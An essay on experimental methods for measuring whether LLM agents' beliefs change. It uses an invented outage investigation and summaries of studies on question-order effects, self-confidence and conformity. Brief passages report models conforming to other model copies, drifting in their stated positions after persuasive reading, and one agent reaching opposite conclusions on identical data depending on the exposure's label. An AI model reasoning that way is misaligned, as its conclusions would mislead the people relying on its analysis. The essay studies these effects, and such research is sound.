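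Even a perfectly stable ranking contains no probabilities. If the causes exclude one another, their probabilities can't add up to more than 1. The cause in place *r* is no more likely than any cause above it, so its probability is at most 1/*r*. The second cause can have any probability from 0 to 0.5, and the fifth from 0 to 0.2. The first cause can have almost any probability. For example, a cause with a probability of 0.15 would come first if the next four had 0.14 each and many unlisted causes shared the rest.

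This lets the engineer check for contradictions in only one direction. An agent contradicts itself if it ranks the release second as a cause but gives it a probability of 0.7 when asked directly. It can consistently rank the release first and still be skeptical of it, as with PANDAS in Ask WhAI.

### Turning a list into a number

To compare a list with a direct answer about one claim, the researcher needs to ask for probabilities as well as ranks. The engineer might write: "List the five most likely main causes of the outage. Give each a probability, and add a line for all other causes. The six probabilities must add up to 1." She sends this prompt to the states saved at 02:30 and 03:00 and gets the following replies, which are invented for this example.

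| Cause | 02:30 | 03:00 |
|---|---|---|
| Database ran out of connections | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Memory leak in the 01:55 release | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| Bad configuration file in the 01:55 release | 0.20 | 0.06 |
| Full disk | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Traffic spike | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| All other causes | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Her claim is that the 01:55 release was the main cause. She could score it in three ways.

| Score for the release | 02:30 | 03:00 | Apparent change |
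|---|---|---|---|
| In first place? | No | Yes | Belief rose |
| Anywhere on the list? | Yes | Yes | No change |
| Sum of matching weights | 0.45 | 0.41 | Belief fell slightly |

The release didn't rank first at 02:30 because the agent had divided its probability between two faults, much as the Llama model divided its confidence among several right answers. Counting the release as present anywhere on the list is too lenient a test, especially for longer lists, so researchers shouldn't compare presence rates between lists of three and lists of ten. Only the sum of the probabilities is on the same scale as a direct answer. If the agent gives the release a probability of 0.60 when asked directly at 02:30, the engineer can compare that with the sum of 0.45, after repeating both probes to find their noise floors.

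The sum of the two weights may also vary less from reply to reply than either weight alone. Its variance is Var(*w*₁) + Var(*w*₂) + 2Cov(*w*₁, *w*₂). If the leak has more weight in one reply and the configuration file has more in the next, the covariance is negative and the variations partly cancel. If each weight has a standard deviation of 0.08 and their correlation is −0.8, the sum has a standard deviation of about 0.05.

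Adding the weights is correct only if the causes are mutually exclusive. If the leak and the configuration file could both be responsible, the probability that at least one of them is responsible lies between 0.25, the larger weight, and 0.45, the sum. Asking for the *main* cause avoids most of this problem.

The line for other causes also matters, because without it the five weights at 02:30 would add up to 0.90. Rescaling them to 1 would raise the release's weight from 0.45 to 0.50, which would be justified only if the agent had listed every possible cause.

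If the expired certificate isn't on the 02:30 list, it has no stated probability, and the true figure could be anything from 0 to the 0.10 on the last line. Filling the gap with a tiny number lets the researcher calculate log-odds, but the result then depends on the number. If the certificate appears at 03:00 with a probability of 0.05, its log-odds have risen by 6.3 with Smolin and Wilder's 0.0001, and by 10.9 with the 0.000001 that Filbry and colleagues use as a floor in a different calculation. It's safer to ask about the certificate directly, on a new copy of the 02:30 state.

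The hardest decision is which entries match the claim, and it can determine whether the same reply is read as belief or doubt. Suppose the new release exhausted the database by opening too many connections. A researcher who counts the database entry as a consequence of the release gets 0.75 at 02:30. One who counts only entries that name the release gets 0.45, and one who had a memory leak in mind gets 0.25.

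Before she reads any replies, the engineer should set the matching rule, including whether a broader cause, a narrower one or a consequence counts as a match, and what to do with duplicates and vague entries such as "software problem". The coders shouldn't know which saved state or prompt a list came from. If two of them disagree about an entry, she can report the sum with and without it.

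## Asking for a top choice and then a stance on it

Each completed field of an entangled query becomes part of the input for the next, as each entry does in a ranked list. For a choice *c*, a stance *t* and a justification *j*, the probability of the whole reply is

P(*c* | *s*, *q*) × P(*t* | *s*, *q*, *c*) × P(*j* | *s*, *q*, *c*, *t*).

This prompt therefore contains three questions in a row, and the agent answers the second and third with its own earlier answers in context.

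If the agent's stance is stronger than it was when she asked about the release directly, the model may have adjusted it to agree with the choice it had just written. Or naming a cause may have led to a more careful assessment of the evidence, in which case the later judgment is better. The stance may also be about a different claim.

### When the claim changes

The last possible explanation is that the two formats measure stances on different claims, which requires no psychological effect. Suppose the agent gives the database a probability of 0.45 and the release 0.30. A direct stance query about the release measures the 0.30, while an entangled query measures the 0.45, because the agent names the database and then takes a stance on it. The agent considers its top choice at least as likely as any rival, so its stances on top choices will tend to be stronger than its stances on a claim the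 researcher picked, even if its beliefs are identical in both cases.

Because the stance question is about the agent's current top choice, the stance answers can also hide a change of mind. The agent may answer "neutral" at both 02:30 and 03:00 even though its top choice has switched from the database to the release.

The engineer can prevent both problems by naming the claim in the stance field: "Name the most likely cause. Then give your position on the claim that the 01:55 release was the main cause." If the stance still differs from the one the agent gives when asked directly, the remaining possible explanations are the earlier answer, the extra reasoning and the wording.

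### Question order in people

Pollsters have long known that an earlier question can change the answer to a later one. Kang describes a Gallup poll from September 1997 that asked whether Bill Clinton and Al Gore were honest and trustworthy. Half the respondents rated Clinton first, and the other half rated Gore first.

| Rated honest and trustworthy | Asked first | Asked second |
|---|---|---|
| Clinton | 50% | 57% |
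| Gore | 68% | 60% |

Each man's rating moved towards the other's, and the gap between the ratings shrank from 18 points to 3. But the share of people who gave the two men different answers was almost the same in both orders (22.1 and 22.5 percent). Checking how often people gave both men the same answer would therefore not have revealed the order effect.

One possible explanation is that some people repeat their first answer. In a simple model that Kang analyses, a respondent repeats the first answer with probability *r* and otherwise answers the second question independently. The second rating then moves toward the first by *r* times the gap between the two first-position ratings. With *r* = 0.4, Gore's rating would fall to 61 percent and Clinton's would rise to 57, close to the poll. But the model also predicts that 30 percent of people would answer differently about the two men, which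 is too many. Kang also notes that the model's predictions fail in other human data.

A researcher can make a language model give the opposite first answer and see what happens to its second. A pollster can't do this with the same person, so the poll can't show whether the first answer affects the second.

### Forcing the first answer

Armstrong (2026), in *Written Once, Read Differently*, ran this experiment on 22 open-weight models with 0.5 to 73 billion parameters. The experiment used six yes-or-no questions about each of 120 subjects, such as chess, tomatoes, penguins and lawyers. The chess questions, for example, included whether chess is a sport and whether it is physically demanding. Pairing every question with every other one about the same subject, in both orders, gave 3,600 pairs.

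For each pair, Armstrong inserted "Yes" as the model's own reply to the first question and read the token probabilities for the second, then repeated this with "No". The two conversations differed in only one token, so any difference in the second answer had to come from the first answer. In the main experiment, the system prompt told the model to answer as a randomly selected adult in an opinion survey.

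The measure is called *coupling*. If ℓ is the log-odds of "Yes" to the second question, then

κ(*q*₁, *q*₂) = ℓ(*q*₂ | first answer "Yes") − ℓ(*q*₂ | first answer "No").

Suppose a model says that chess is physically demanding with probability 0.30 after it has called chess a sport, and 0.20 after it has denied this. The log-odds are −0.85 and −1.39, so the coupling is 0.54. This means the odds of a second "Yes" are about 1.7 times as high after a first "Yes" as after a first "No". Now suppose the second question is whether chess is mainly a hobby, and the probabilities are 0.60 and 0.75. The log-odds are 0.41 and 1.10, so the coupling is −0.69. A second "Yes" is now less likely after a first "Yes" than after a first "No", which is sensible if sports and hobbies are partly opposed.

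In 21 of the models, changing the first answer moved the probability of answering "Yes" to the second question by an average of 6 to 22 percentage points. In the smallest Qwen3 model, the average was 71 points. The direction of the change was much less consistent. A first "Yes" made a second "Yes" more likely for every pair of questions in that small model, but for only 12 percent of pairs in a later Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters. In 15 of the 19 instruction-tuned models (those further trained to follow instructions), a first "Yes" lowered the odds of a second "Yes" more often than it raised them.

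### One direction inside the model

Armstrong also looked for the mechanism behind this influence. At each layer of the network, a model represents every token as a list of numbers, which defines a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Subtracting the point for an inserted "No" from the point for an inserted "Yes" gives a direction for each question. Pairs of questions with more similar directions tended to have more positive coupling (rank correlations of 0.43 to 0.85, depending on the model). The relationship held when Armstrong controlled for the similarity of the questions' wording.

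Averaging the directions over many questions gives one shared direction, *g*. Armstrong then removed its influence, a procedure called *ablation*. At each token and across a band of layers, the software replaced the model's state *h* with

*h* − (*h* · *g* − *m*)*g*,

where *m* is the usual value of *h* · *g* in ordinary text. The state keeps all its other information but no longer varies along *g*. This left at most 17 percent of the coupling in any model. Removing a random direction instead left at least 75 percent.

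So the same component, *g*, carries most of the influence whether the questions are about chess or lawyers. This makes it less likely that the models were working out what follows from chess being a sport. But even the mildest version of the ablation made two small Qwen3 models reverse 34 and 40 percent of their answers to questions asked alone, which suggests that *g* also holds part of a general tendency to say yes or no. Armstrong does not recommend using the ablation in practice without testing it on the task.

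When Armstrong added a fixed amount of the shared direction *g* to the model's state, "Yes" became more likely on some questions and less likely on others. It became less likely on 0 to 21 percent of questions in three base models, which had no instruction tuning, and on 14 to 49 percent in their tuned counterparts. In the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with mostly negative coupling, the figure was 96 percent.

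The system prompt can reverse the effect as well. When Armstrong told that model to be a helpful assistant instead of a survey respondent, the share of pairs with positive coupling rose from 12 to 81 percent, with the same weights and questions. In five other models, the share changed by less than 18 points. A researcher who asks one agent prompted as a cautious pediatrician and another prompted as a confident neurologist for a top choice and then a stance on it therefore can't assume that naming the choice first shifts both stances in the same direction.

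Two features of the experiment limit what it implies for entangled queries. About two-thirds of the tuned models' second answers were saturated, meaning they had a probability of at least 0.99 when Armstrong asked the second question on its own, so a shift in log-odds would often leave the visible answer unchanged. The experiment also always paired two different questions, whereas in an entangled query the stance is often about the choice itself.

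### Confidence in one's own answer

Gemma 3 12B, a Google model, became more confident in an answer just because the prompt showed that it had given that answer before. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked the model which of two latitudes belonged to a given city. They then asked again, either leaving its first answer in the conversation or replacing it with "xx". The second prompt either included advice attributed to another model with a stated accuracy or gave no advice.

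Across all kinds of advice, Gemma changed its answer in 13.1 percent of cases when its first answer was visible and 32.5 percent when it was hidden. With no advice and the answer visible, it never changed its answer, and its confidence was 21 percentage points too high. With the answer hidden, its confidence was almost exactly right. Showing the answer should have made no difference, because the model had sampled it from probabilities it could recalculate from the same question. The answer did not depend on any earlier work that was now hidden from the model.

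Kumaran and colleagues ruled out simple copying with an easy task, choosing the even number from a pair. When they replaced the model's correct answer with the wrong one, it abandoned the wrong answer 74.5 percent of the time. But the effect depended on whose answer it was. When they attributed the visible answer to another language model, Gemma changed the answer 33.2 percent of the time, about as often as when the answer was hidden (31.3 percent).

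Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, found a similar effect on stated confidence. For general-knowledge questions with four options, they put each option into the conversation in turn, either as the model's own reply or in the user's message, and asked the model how likely that option was to be correct. The table shows how many percentage points more confident models were when the answer appeared as their own.

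| How the model gave its confidence | Average of six open models | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability of "true" | 15.8 | 7.6 |
| Stated percentage | 18.1 | 11.2 |
| Seven verbal levels, "very low" to "very high" | 26.8 | 22.2 |

The gap is widest for verbal levels, the format closest to a stance label. The gap also varies a lot between models. For verbal levels, it was 46 points in a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model but less than 3 in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model.

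Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues recommend presenting the model's answer as user input before asking for confidence. This improved calibration, the match between stated confidence and accuracy, but the models were overconfident either way. Only one of the four options could be right, so the confidences should have added up to 100 percent. On average they added up to between 135 and 243 percent when the options were presented as the user's answers, and between 198 and 315 percent when they were presented as the model's. Almost anything that lowered confidence would therefore have improved calibration, so the result doesn't show that models report their true opinion when the answer is presented as the user's.

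These findings fit with Armstrong's negative couplings once it is clear what the stance is about. Naming a top choice will probably inflate the agent's stance on that choice. If the agent has just named a rival to a fixed claim, its stance on the claim could shift in either direction, so the researcher has to measure the effect. In Ask WhAI, the target of the entangled stance is ambiguous, so the expected direction of the effect is unclear.

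### When an earlier answer is a useful premise

Agreement with an earlier answer is not always a fault. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, Vitali and Banaji (2026) told two older models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o, about a man and a woman at a hospital, one a doctor and the other a nurse. The models estimated the chance that each person was the doctor, learned that one of the two people had performed surgery, and estimated again. They also estimated what percentages of doctors and nurses perform surgery, either at the start of the conversation or at the end, with half of the conversations using each order.

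When it came first, Claude was 100 percent sure in all 210 conversations that the person who had performed surgery was the doctor. When it came last, Claude's median confidence was 95 percent. Vitali and Banaji measure the order effect with a rank-biserial correlation. This is calculated by comparing every answer from one order with every answer from the other, then subtracting the share of comparisons that go one way from the share that go the other way. The correlation was 0.74 for Claude, 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.33 for people who had done the same task in an earlier study. In a second scenario, about a pilot and a flight attendant, the order affected the models but not the people.

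Claude's shift looks more like reasoning than stubbornness. In nearly every conversation, the models answered that no nurses perform surgery. If so, anyone who has performed surgery must be the doctor, and 100 percent is the only consistent answer. Asking about nurses first put that premise in context before Claude had to use it. However, people in the earlier study tended to say that some nurses do perform surgery, so the answer that better fit the preceding fields rested on a cruder assumption and isn't necessarily closer to the truth.

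### Justification before or after the verdict

A model that writes from left to right can use a justification to reach its verdict only if the justification comes first, so one might expect the order to matter a good deal. Even when the justification comes afterwards, the request for it may influence the verdict.

Devasier (2026), in *Reasoning or Rationalization?*, found little difference in accuracy. Three models judged 500 real-world claims true or false from supplied evidence.

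| Model | Verdict first | Justification first | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69.7% | 72.5% | +2.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 89.5% | 88.0% | −1.5 |
| LLaDA-8B | 86.2% | 89.0% | +2.8 |

These figures are evidence against a large general effect, but only Llama provides a straightforward test. Qwen3 reasoned before writing either field, so its verdict could draw on that reasoning in both orders. LLaDA, a diffusion model, can fill in its reply in any order, and its verdict was fixed within the first few steps whichever field came first. Devasier also ran each condition only once.

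Accuracy can also stay similar while many verdicts change. A gain of 2.8 points on 500 claims is a net gain of 14 correct verdicts. Llama may have corrected 14 verdicts and made no new errors, or it may have corrected 64 and made 50 new errors. In the second case, the order changed 114 verdicts, or 23 percent, and the net gain could easily be due to chance. Someone studying an agent's beliefs needs to know how many answers changed, which requires comparing the two verdicts on each claim.

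A justification that comes after the verdict is also poor evidence of why the model chose that verdict. Devasier inserted the wrong verdict into LLaDA's reply and let the model fill in the justification. In 44 percent of cases, the justification contradicted the verdict and supported the right answer. In the other 56 percent, the model defended the wrong verdict, usually with faulty logic and sometimes with invented facts. When LLaDA then chose a verdict from these flawed justifications, its accuracy was 57.3 percent, compared with 97.1 percent from justifications written by people. These tests depend on LLaDA's ability to fill gaps, so the percentages may not apply to ordinary models. But asking for a hasty justification first still seems risky, since a bad justification can lead to a wrong verdict.

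### Separating the causes

The engineer can find out why an entangled query shifted the agent's stance by taking the prompt apart. She puts each of these probes to fresh copies of one saved state:

1. Ask for the top choice alone. In separate branches, ask for a stance on the release and for a stance on whichever cause the agent usually chooses.
2. Ask for the choice and then a stance on the release. Repeat with the stance first.
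3. Insert each plausible cause as the agent's top choice, then ask for a stance on the release.
4. Ask the agent to summarise the evidence for and against each cause without choosing one, then ask for a stance on the release.

The stance is about the release in every branch except the one about the agent's usual choice. The third step follows the protocol Kang used for pairs of survey questions, which fixes each possible first answer in turn and records the second answer that follows it.

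If only the target has changed, the agent will take the same stance on the cause it chose whether she uses the original entangled query or asks about that cause directly, and its stance on the release will be the same in every branch. The other two explanations imply different patterns. The percentages below are invented and show how often the agent answers "believes" about the release.

| Probe | Only the target changed | Pressure to agree | Extra reasoning |
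|---|---|---|---|
| Stance on the release alone | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| "Release" inserted as top choice, then stance | 30% | 60% | 45% |
| "Database" inserted as top choice, then stance | 30% | 10% | 45% |
| Evidence summary, then stance | 30% | 30% | 45% |

If pressure to agree explains the shift in stance, the stance should follow whichever cause she inserts as the agent's top choice. The logs are the same in both branches, so the inserted choice must be responsible for any difference between them. If extra reasoning explains the shift, the stance should move the same way whichever cause she inserts, and also after a summary that commits the agent to nothing. Real results may well show a mixture of the two effects.

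Inserting the choice is essential because the effects of the pressure can cancel out on average. Suppose the agent, choosing for itself, names the release in 40 percent of replies and the database in 60 percent. Using the percentages in the "pressure to agree" column, the overall rate is 0.4 × 60 + 0.6 × 10 = 30 percent, the same as for the direct stance query. Comparing only the averages would suggest that the first field had no effect, even though the rate differs by 50 points depending on which choice is in that field.

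If the agent's stance shifts toward the inserted choice, the engineer can repeat the test with the same cause presented as a colleague's guess. If the stance no longer shifts, the agent was responding to its own commitment. This happened with Gemma when the answer was attributed to another model. If the stance still shifts, any mention of the cause may have the same effect.

The pattern for extra reasoning needs a further check, since a general drift towards "yes" would produce the same pattern. She can check this by asking the same branches about the opposite claim, that the main cause was something other than the release. To find out whether the reasoning improved the judgment, she needs to use past outages with known causes and see whether the stance moves towards the truth.

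Reversing the fields helps locate the influence. When the stance comes first, the agent has no earlier answer to agree with. If the stance still differs from the one the agent gives when asked for it alone, the template itself must be responsible, perhaps through an instruction to reconcile the fields. Reversal can also reveal an order effect even when the two answers always agree. In one of Kang's pairs, the model answered "yes" to both questions with probability 0.39 and "no" to both with probability 0.61. In the other order, it answered "no" to both every time.

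If a model answers immediately, inserting a choice affects the next field in the same way as letting the model write that choice itself, because the next field depends only on the text in context. This isn't true of a model that reasons first, since it may decide on every field before writing any of them. If it does, reversing the fields will reveal little. An inserted choice may also contradict the reasoning above it. The engineer can instead have the agent reason in response to a neutral prompt, save several of the resulting passages, and add each probe to a separate copy of each passage.

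She should also check that her software generates replies correctly in batches. Kang found that one later version of his software distorted replies when it produced many in a single batch, but not when it produced them one at a time.

The number of replies she needs per probe depends on which cause she wants to detect. About a dozen would usually reveal a difference as large as the one between 60 and 10 percent. She would need about 160 to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference between 30 and 45 percent.

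## Separating a probe effect from a change of belief

The engineer can learn how the question affects the answer by comparing probes on one saved state. To find out whether evidence changed the agent's belief, she also has to vary the state and ask every question in every state. Statisticians call this a *crossed design*.

### The design in order

1. Fix one target claim and one scoring scale. The claim here is that the 01:55 release was the main cause of the outage. Every probe ends with "Is it more likely than not that the 01:55 release was the main cause? Answer yes or no", and the score is the share of "yes" replies.
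2. Save the agent's state, add the evidence (here, a memory dump) and save the state again.
3. Put every format to both states, each time in a separate fork.
4. Repeat each combination of state and format, called a *cell*, to measure the noise floor.
5. Return to the first saved state and create a control branch by adding irrelevant text of the same length instead of the memory dump. Put the same probes to it.
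6. Repeat the whole procedure on separately generated runs.

The engineer compares two formats. The direct query asks only the yes-or-no question. The list-first query asks for the five most likely causes and then asks the same question, so she doesn't have to decide which listed causes count as the release. The score measures the agent's chance of saying "yes", not its confidence, but it does so in every cell.

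She adds the memory dump herself because an agent left to work until 03:00 would read other logs and write notes, so the second state would differ from the first in many ways. The control text should resemble the evidence as closely as possible. She could use a dump from an unrelated machine, split into the same number of messages as the evidence. The number should match because extra messages alone can change a small model's answers, as the coin-flipping task in BayesBench showed.

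### An invented example

Suppose the experiment gives these shares of "yes" replies.

| Format | Before the dump | After the dump | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct query | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| List-first query | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.20 |
| Format effect | 0.25 | 0.25 | |

The dump raised the score by 0.20 in both formats, and asking for a list first raised it by 0.25 both before and after the dump. If the engineer had used the direct query before the dump and the list-first query after it, she would have reported a change of 0.45, of which 0.25 came from the switch of format. If she had reversed the formats, the score would have fallen from 0.55 to 0.50, and she might have concluded that the dump cast doubt on the release.

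The standard error of the change in the direct query is

√[*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)/*n* + *p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n*],

where *p*₀ and *p*₁ are the shares before and after and *n* is the number of answers per cell. With 40 answers per cell it is about 0.11, so a 95 percent interval for the change runs from roughly −0.01 to 0.41. With 200 answers the standard error is about 0.05 and the interval runs from 0.11 to 0.29.

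Suppose the score for the direct query goes from 0.30 to 0.34 in the control branch. Reading any text of that length apparently adds 0.04, which leaves 0.16 for the evidence. Both branches start from the same saved state, so the starting score cancels and the evidence effect is 0.50 − 0.34. The standard error of this difference is again about 0.11 with 40 answers per cell and 0.05 with 200, so only the larger experiment gives convincing evidence that the content of the dump mattered. The list-first query needs its own control cell because irrelevant text may affect it differently.

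### The same example on log-odds

Analysts often fit a model to such results on the log-odds scale. For two states and two formats, it is

log-odds of "yes" = *μ* + *αS* + *βF* + *γSF*.

*S* is 0 before the evidence and 1 after it. *F* is 0 for the direct query and 1 for the list-first query.

- *μ* is the starting point, the log-odds for the direct query before the evidence. In the example it is −0.85.
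- *α* is the state term, the change in the direct query's log-odds after the evidence. It is 0.85.
- *β* is the format term, the gap between the two formats before the evidence. It is 1.05.
- *γ* is the state-by-format interaction, the amount by which the list-first query changed more than the direct query. It is 0.05.

The answer to the list-first query changed by *α* + *γ* = 0.90. If *γ* is zero, the evidence changed the answers to both formats equally, and the format only adds a constant. The control branch adds a third state with its own term, which is 0.18 in the example. The evidence then accounts for 0.66 of the direct query's 0.85 change.

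Whether there is an interaction can depend on the scale. If the list-first score had risen from 0.85 to 0.93, the increase would have been only 0.08, compared with 0.20 for the direct query. In log-odds, both scores would have risen by 0.85. The engineer should choose the scale before she sees the results, so that she can't pick whichever one makes the formats agree. Because the score is a share of "yes" replies and not a stated probability, equal steps in its log-odds need not represent equal amounts of evidence.

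Interactions are also harder to detect than changes. In the example, the difference between the two formats' changes has a standard error of 0.15 with 40 answers per cell. The engineer would need about 700 answers per cell to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of 0.10.

### Measuring the noise floor

Setting the sampling temperature to 0, which makes the software pick the most probable token every time, doesn't guarantee identical replies. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o each of 198 hard science questions three times at this setting, in separate calls. Pairs of answers to the same question disagreed 22.4 percent of the time, and 62 questions received at least two different answers. Tiny numerical differences on a provider's servers can change which token is picked when two are almost equally probable, and the replies then diverge.

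Hao and colleagues also showed the model its earlier answer and asked again. The model changed 8.8 percent of its answers when told to "answer this question again" and 16.7 percent when told to "reconsider". The 8.8 percent rate is less than half the rate of disagreement between fresh calls, probably because seeing its earlier answer made the model more likely to repeat it. Asking again in the same conversation can therefore make the noise floor look too low. The difference between the "answer again" and "reconsider" rates is a probe effect, since only the wording differed.

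Noise inflates any count of changed answers. It doesn't inflate the change in the share of "yes" replies, because random switches from "yes" to "no" and from "no" to "yes" cancel on average.

### What a control branch can reveal

In their main experiment, Hao and colleagues had five copies of GPT-4o answer multiple-choice questions. On 1,040 questions where the copies disagreed, each copy answered again in three separate branches.

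| What the copy received | Answers that changed |
|---|---|
| A request to reconsider, with no new information | 36.98% |
| The other copies' answers | 46.85% |
| The other copies' answers and reasoning | 50.56% |

Without the first branch as a control, a researcher might have attributed all of the 46.85 percent to the influence of the other copies. Subtracting the control's rate leaves 9.9 percentage points. This is the net difference between the 1,094 cases, out of 5,200, that changed only when the copy saw the others' answers and the 581 that changed only when it didn't.

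Hao and colleagues also use a stricter measure, which counts only the 3,277 cases in which the model kept its answer on reconsideration. In 29.3 percent of these, the model switched to another copy's answer when it saw the other copies' answers. But keeping an answer once is weak evidence that the answer is stable. An agent that keeps its answer 80 percent of the time, whatever it reads, will usually pass this test and may then switch by chance when it sees the other answers. Repeating the reconsideration control several times would filter out more of these unstable answers.

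The control can also cause changes. Qwen3-Plus changed 74.07 percent of its answers when asked to reconsider, but 47.83 percent when it saw other answers. Subtracting the first rate from the second would give an effect of −26 points for seeing other answers. The control branch should therefore use the same instruction as the evidence branch, so that the two differ only in whether the added text is relevant.

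In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) questioned models before and after reading, web research, attempts at persuasion, and debates about moral dilemmas and safety questions. They used three measures: a forced choice between two statements, a rating from 0 to 100, and an action from which another model inferred a position. They kept each measure the same before and after, so a switch of format can't explain the changes. The study had no control condition in which models read irrelevant text.

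| Model | Changed sides on the forced choice | Average movement of the rating, in points | Changed position in its actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7% | 29.2 | 40.6% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4% | 18.0 | 23.9% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 24.9% | 19.1 | 40.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4% | 13.4 | 17.8% |

On the forced choice, Claude 4 Sonnet looks about as stable as GPT-OSS-120B and much more stable than DeepSeek V3.1, but its rating moved slightly more than DeepSeek's. A threshold could explain the difference. The model may switch sides when its rating goes from 45 to 55 but not when it falls from 95 to 55.

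In the reading task, models read up to 80,000 words of conservative or progressive political writing. Their forced choices tended to shift towards the politics of the text. This is good evidence that the content mattered, because length alone can't explain shifts in opposite directions. But it doesn't show how much reading a long text would have changed the answers regardless of its content.

Geng and colleagues then used ten survey topics to test which sentences were responsible. Grok 4 changed sides in 90 percent of cases after reading three conservative texts. The figure was still 90 percent when they blanked out the 200 sentences closest in meaning to each topic, and it was 76.7 percent when Grok read only the ten closest sentences. They conclude that the broader framing of the texts drives the shift more than specific information does. But the ten closest sentences alone produced most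 of the effect, and each figure rests on only about 30 answers. The test also lacked an equally long text on a nonpolitical subject, such as gardening, which would have shown whether the shift depended on political content.

### Repeating whole runs

Two hundred answers from one pair of saved states give a precise estimate for that pair, but they are not independent evidence about other runs because they all share one history. In another investigation, the agent might have read the database log first and reacted quite differently to the memory dump.

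If the true change varies between runs with a standard deviation *σ*, the standard error of the average change over *k* runs is

√[(*σ*² + *v*/*n*)/*k*],

where *n* is the number of answers per cell in each run and *v* is the sum of *p*(1 − *p*) over the two cells. In the example *v* is 0.46. Suppose *σ* is 0.15. One run with 200 answers per cell gives a standard error of 0.16, nearly all of it due to the choice of run. Ten runs with 20 answers per cell use the same number of probes and give 0.07. An engineer with only one run can't estimate *σ*, so she may report the misleading figure of 0.05.

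The simplest remedy is to calculate the change within each run and treat each run as one observation. Hao and colleagues did something similar with questions. Because five copies answered each question, they resampled whole questions to calculate their intervals. Their interval for the 29.3 percent figure was 27.5 to 31.2 percent. Treating all 3,277 cases as independent would have given roughly 27.7 to 30.9 percent, so the dependence made little difference there, but it can matter much more with one long agent run.

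In *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents*, Yang (2026) had four agents analyse data on whether an exposure causes throat cancer. The numbers were identical, but the files called the exposure COVID-19 vaccination, exposure X or alcohol use. Yang generated ten datasets for each label and ran every agent five times on each dataset. Each agent's 50 runs per label form ten groups, because runs on the same dataset share its chance variation. With GLM-5.2, 12 percent of the vaccination runs and 100 percent of the alcohol runs ended in the conclusion that the exposure caused cancer. However, changing the label also changes the claim being tested, so an agent with different prior beliefs about alcohol and vaccines could reasonably reach different conclusions.

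### Reading the pattern

The table shows five patterns that the engineer might find, with invented numbers. In each case she would also subtract the control.

| Pattern | Direct query | List-first query |
|---|---|---|
| Parallel change | 0.30 to 0.50 | 0.55 to 0.75 |
| Change in one format only | 0.30 to 0.31 | 0.55 to 0.75 |
| Opposite changes | 0.30 to 0.50 | 0.75 to 0.55 |
| Change within noise | 0.30 to 0.36 | 0.55 to 0.58 |
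| Answers stuck at a limit | 1.00 to 1.00 | 0.55 to 0.75 |

Parallel change across formats is the best evidence of a change of belief that this design can give. The agent says "yes" more often in some formats than in others, but the measured effect of the dump is the same in each.

If only the list-first answers change, the evidence may have changed which causes the agent thinks of. For example, after reading the dump, it may put the leak at the top of its list and then answer the final question to match. Or its confidence may have risen, but not enough for it to say "yes" to the direct query. Asking fresh copies of the agent for a numerical probability would help distinguish these explanations. Until then, the engineer should report a change in the list-first answers, not a general change of belief.

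Opposite changes average to zero, so pooling the results would make it look as if the dump had no effect. If there are enough answers to rule out chance, opposite changes mean that the two probes don't measure one quantity in the same way. She should first look for a coding error, such as a reversed answer option, and then check the justifications to see whether the agent took "main cause" to mean the same thing in both formats.

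A change within noise doesn't show that the agent's belief stayed the same. With 40 answers per cell, the interval for the direct query in that row runs from about −0.15 to 0.27, which includes the change of 0.20 in the first row. To claim that the agent didn't change its mind, the engineer has to state in advance the largest change she would ignore and collect enough answers to rule out anything larger.

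In Yang's data, adding a sentence to say that the question was about the exposure's total causal effect raised GLM-5.2's rate of "yes" conclusions for vaccination from 12 to 28 percent. Labelling two variables as measured after the exposure raised it to 46 percent. The rate for alcohol was 100 percent throughout. Because that rate could not rise, we can't tell whether the clarifications affected only the vaccination runs or pushed both toward "yes."

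To avoid infinite log-odds when answers are unanimous, researchers often add half a "yes" and half a "no" to the counts, but the result then depends on the number of repeats. Forty "yes" replies out of 40 give log-odds of 4.4, and 200 out of 200 give 6.0. This difference comes only from the sample size, but it could be mistaken for a change of belief.

### When the scale or the concept changes

Researchers who survey people before and after a training course have a related problem, because the course can change how people understand the questions. In 1976, Golembiewski, Billingsley and Yeager distinguished three kinds of change. In *alpha change*, the thing the question measures really changes. In *beta change*, respondents recalibrate the scale, so a 4 no longer means the same thing. In *gamma change*, they redefine the concept itself. *The Measurement and Control of Beta Change* explains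 that a researcher can infer alpha change only after ruling out the other two.

*Response shift in patient-reported outcomes* describes a case that Howard and colleagues reported in 1979. After a programme meant to reduce dogmatism, participants rated themselves as *more* dogmatic, although in interviews they described the programme as beneficial. Howard attributed the higher ratings to a change in their standard for dogmatism. He proposed a *then-test*, in which people rate their starting point again after the programme. Suppose a participant rates herself 3 before the programme and 4 after it, then re-rates her starting point as 6. By her new standard, her dogmatism fell by 2 points, from 6 to 4. The 3-point difference between her two ratings of the starting point comes from the change in her standard.

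The engineer has the original saved state, so she doesn't need the agent to remember its earlier view. She still has to check that the agent applies the same standard in both states. One way is to ask the same kind of question in each state about an unrelated case, such as a short description of a kitchen fire with two possible causes. This case works like a decoy claim. If the answers about it shift too, the agent's standard of proof or its tendency to say "yes" has probably changed.

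A redefined concept needs a different check. If the agent reads a company policy that defines the "main cause" of an outage as the earliest fault in the chain, its answer about the release may go from "no" to "yes" while its account of the events stays the same. The engineer can define the term in every probe and ask separately about the facts, such as whether the release leaked memory and whether the leak made the database fail. The bulletin in Ask WhAI may have had a similar effect. It reported that a medical body recognises infection-triggered syndromes as a research focus, which is weak evidence about one girl's illness but could make the diagnosis more acceptable to a cautious pediatrician.

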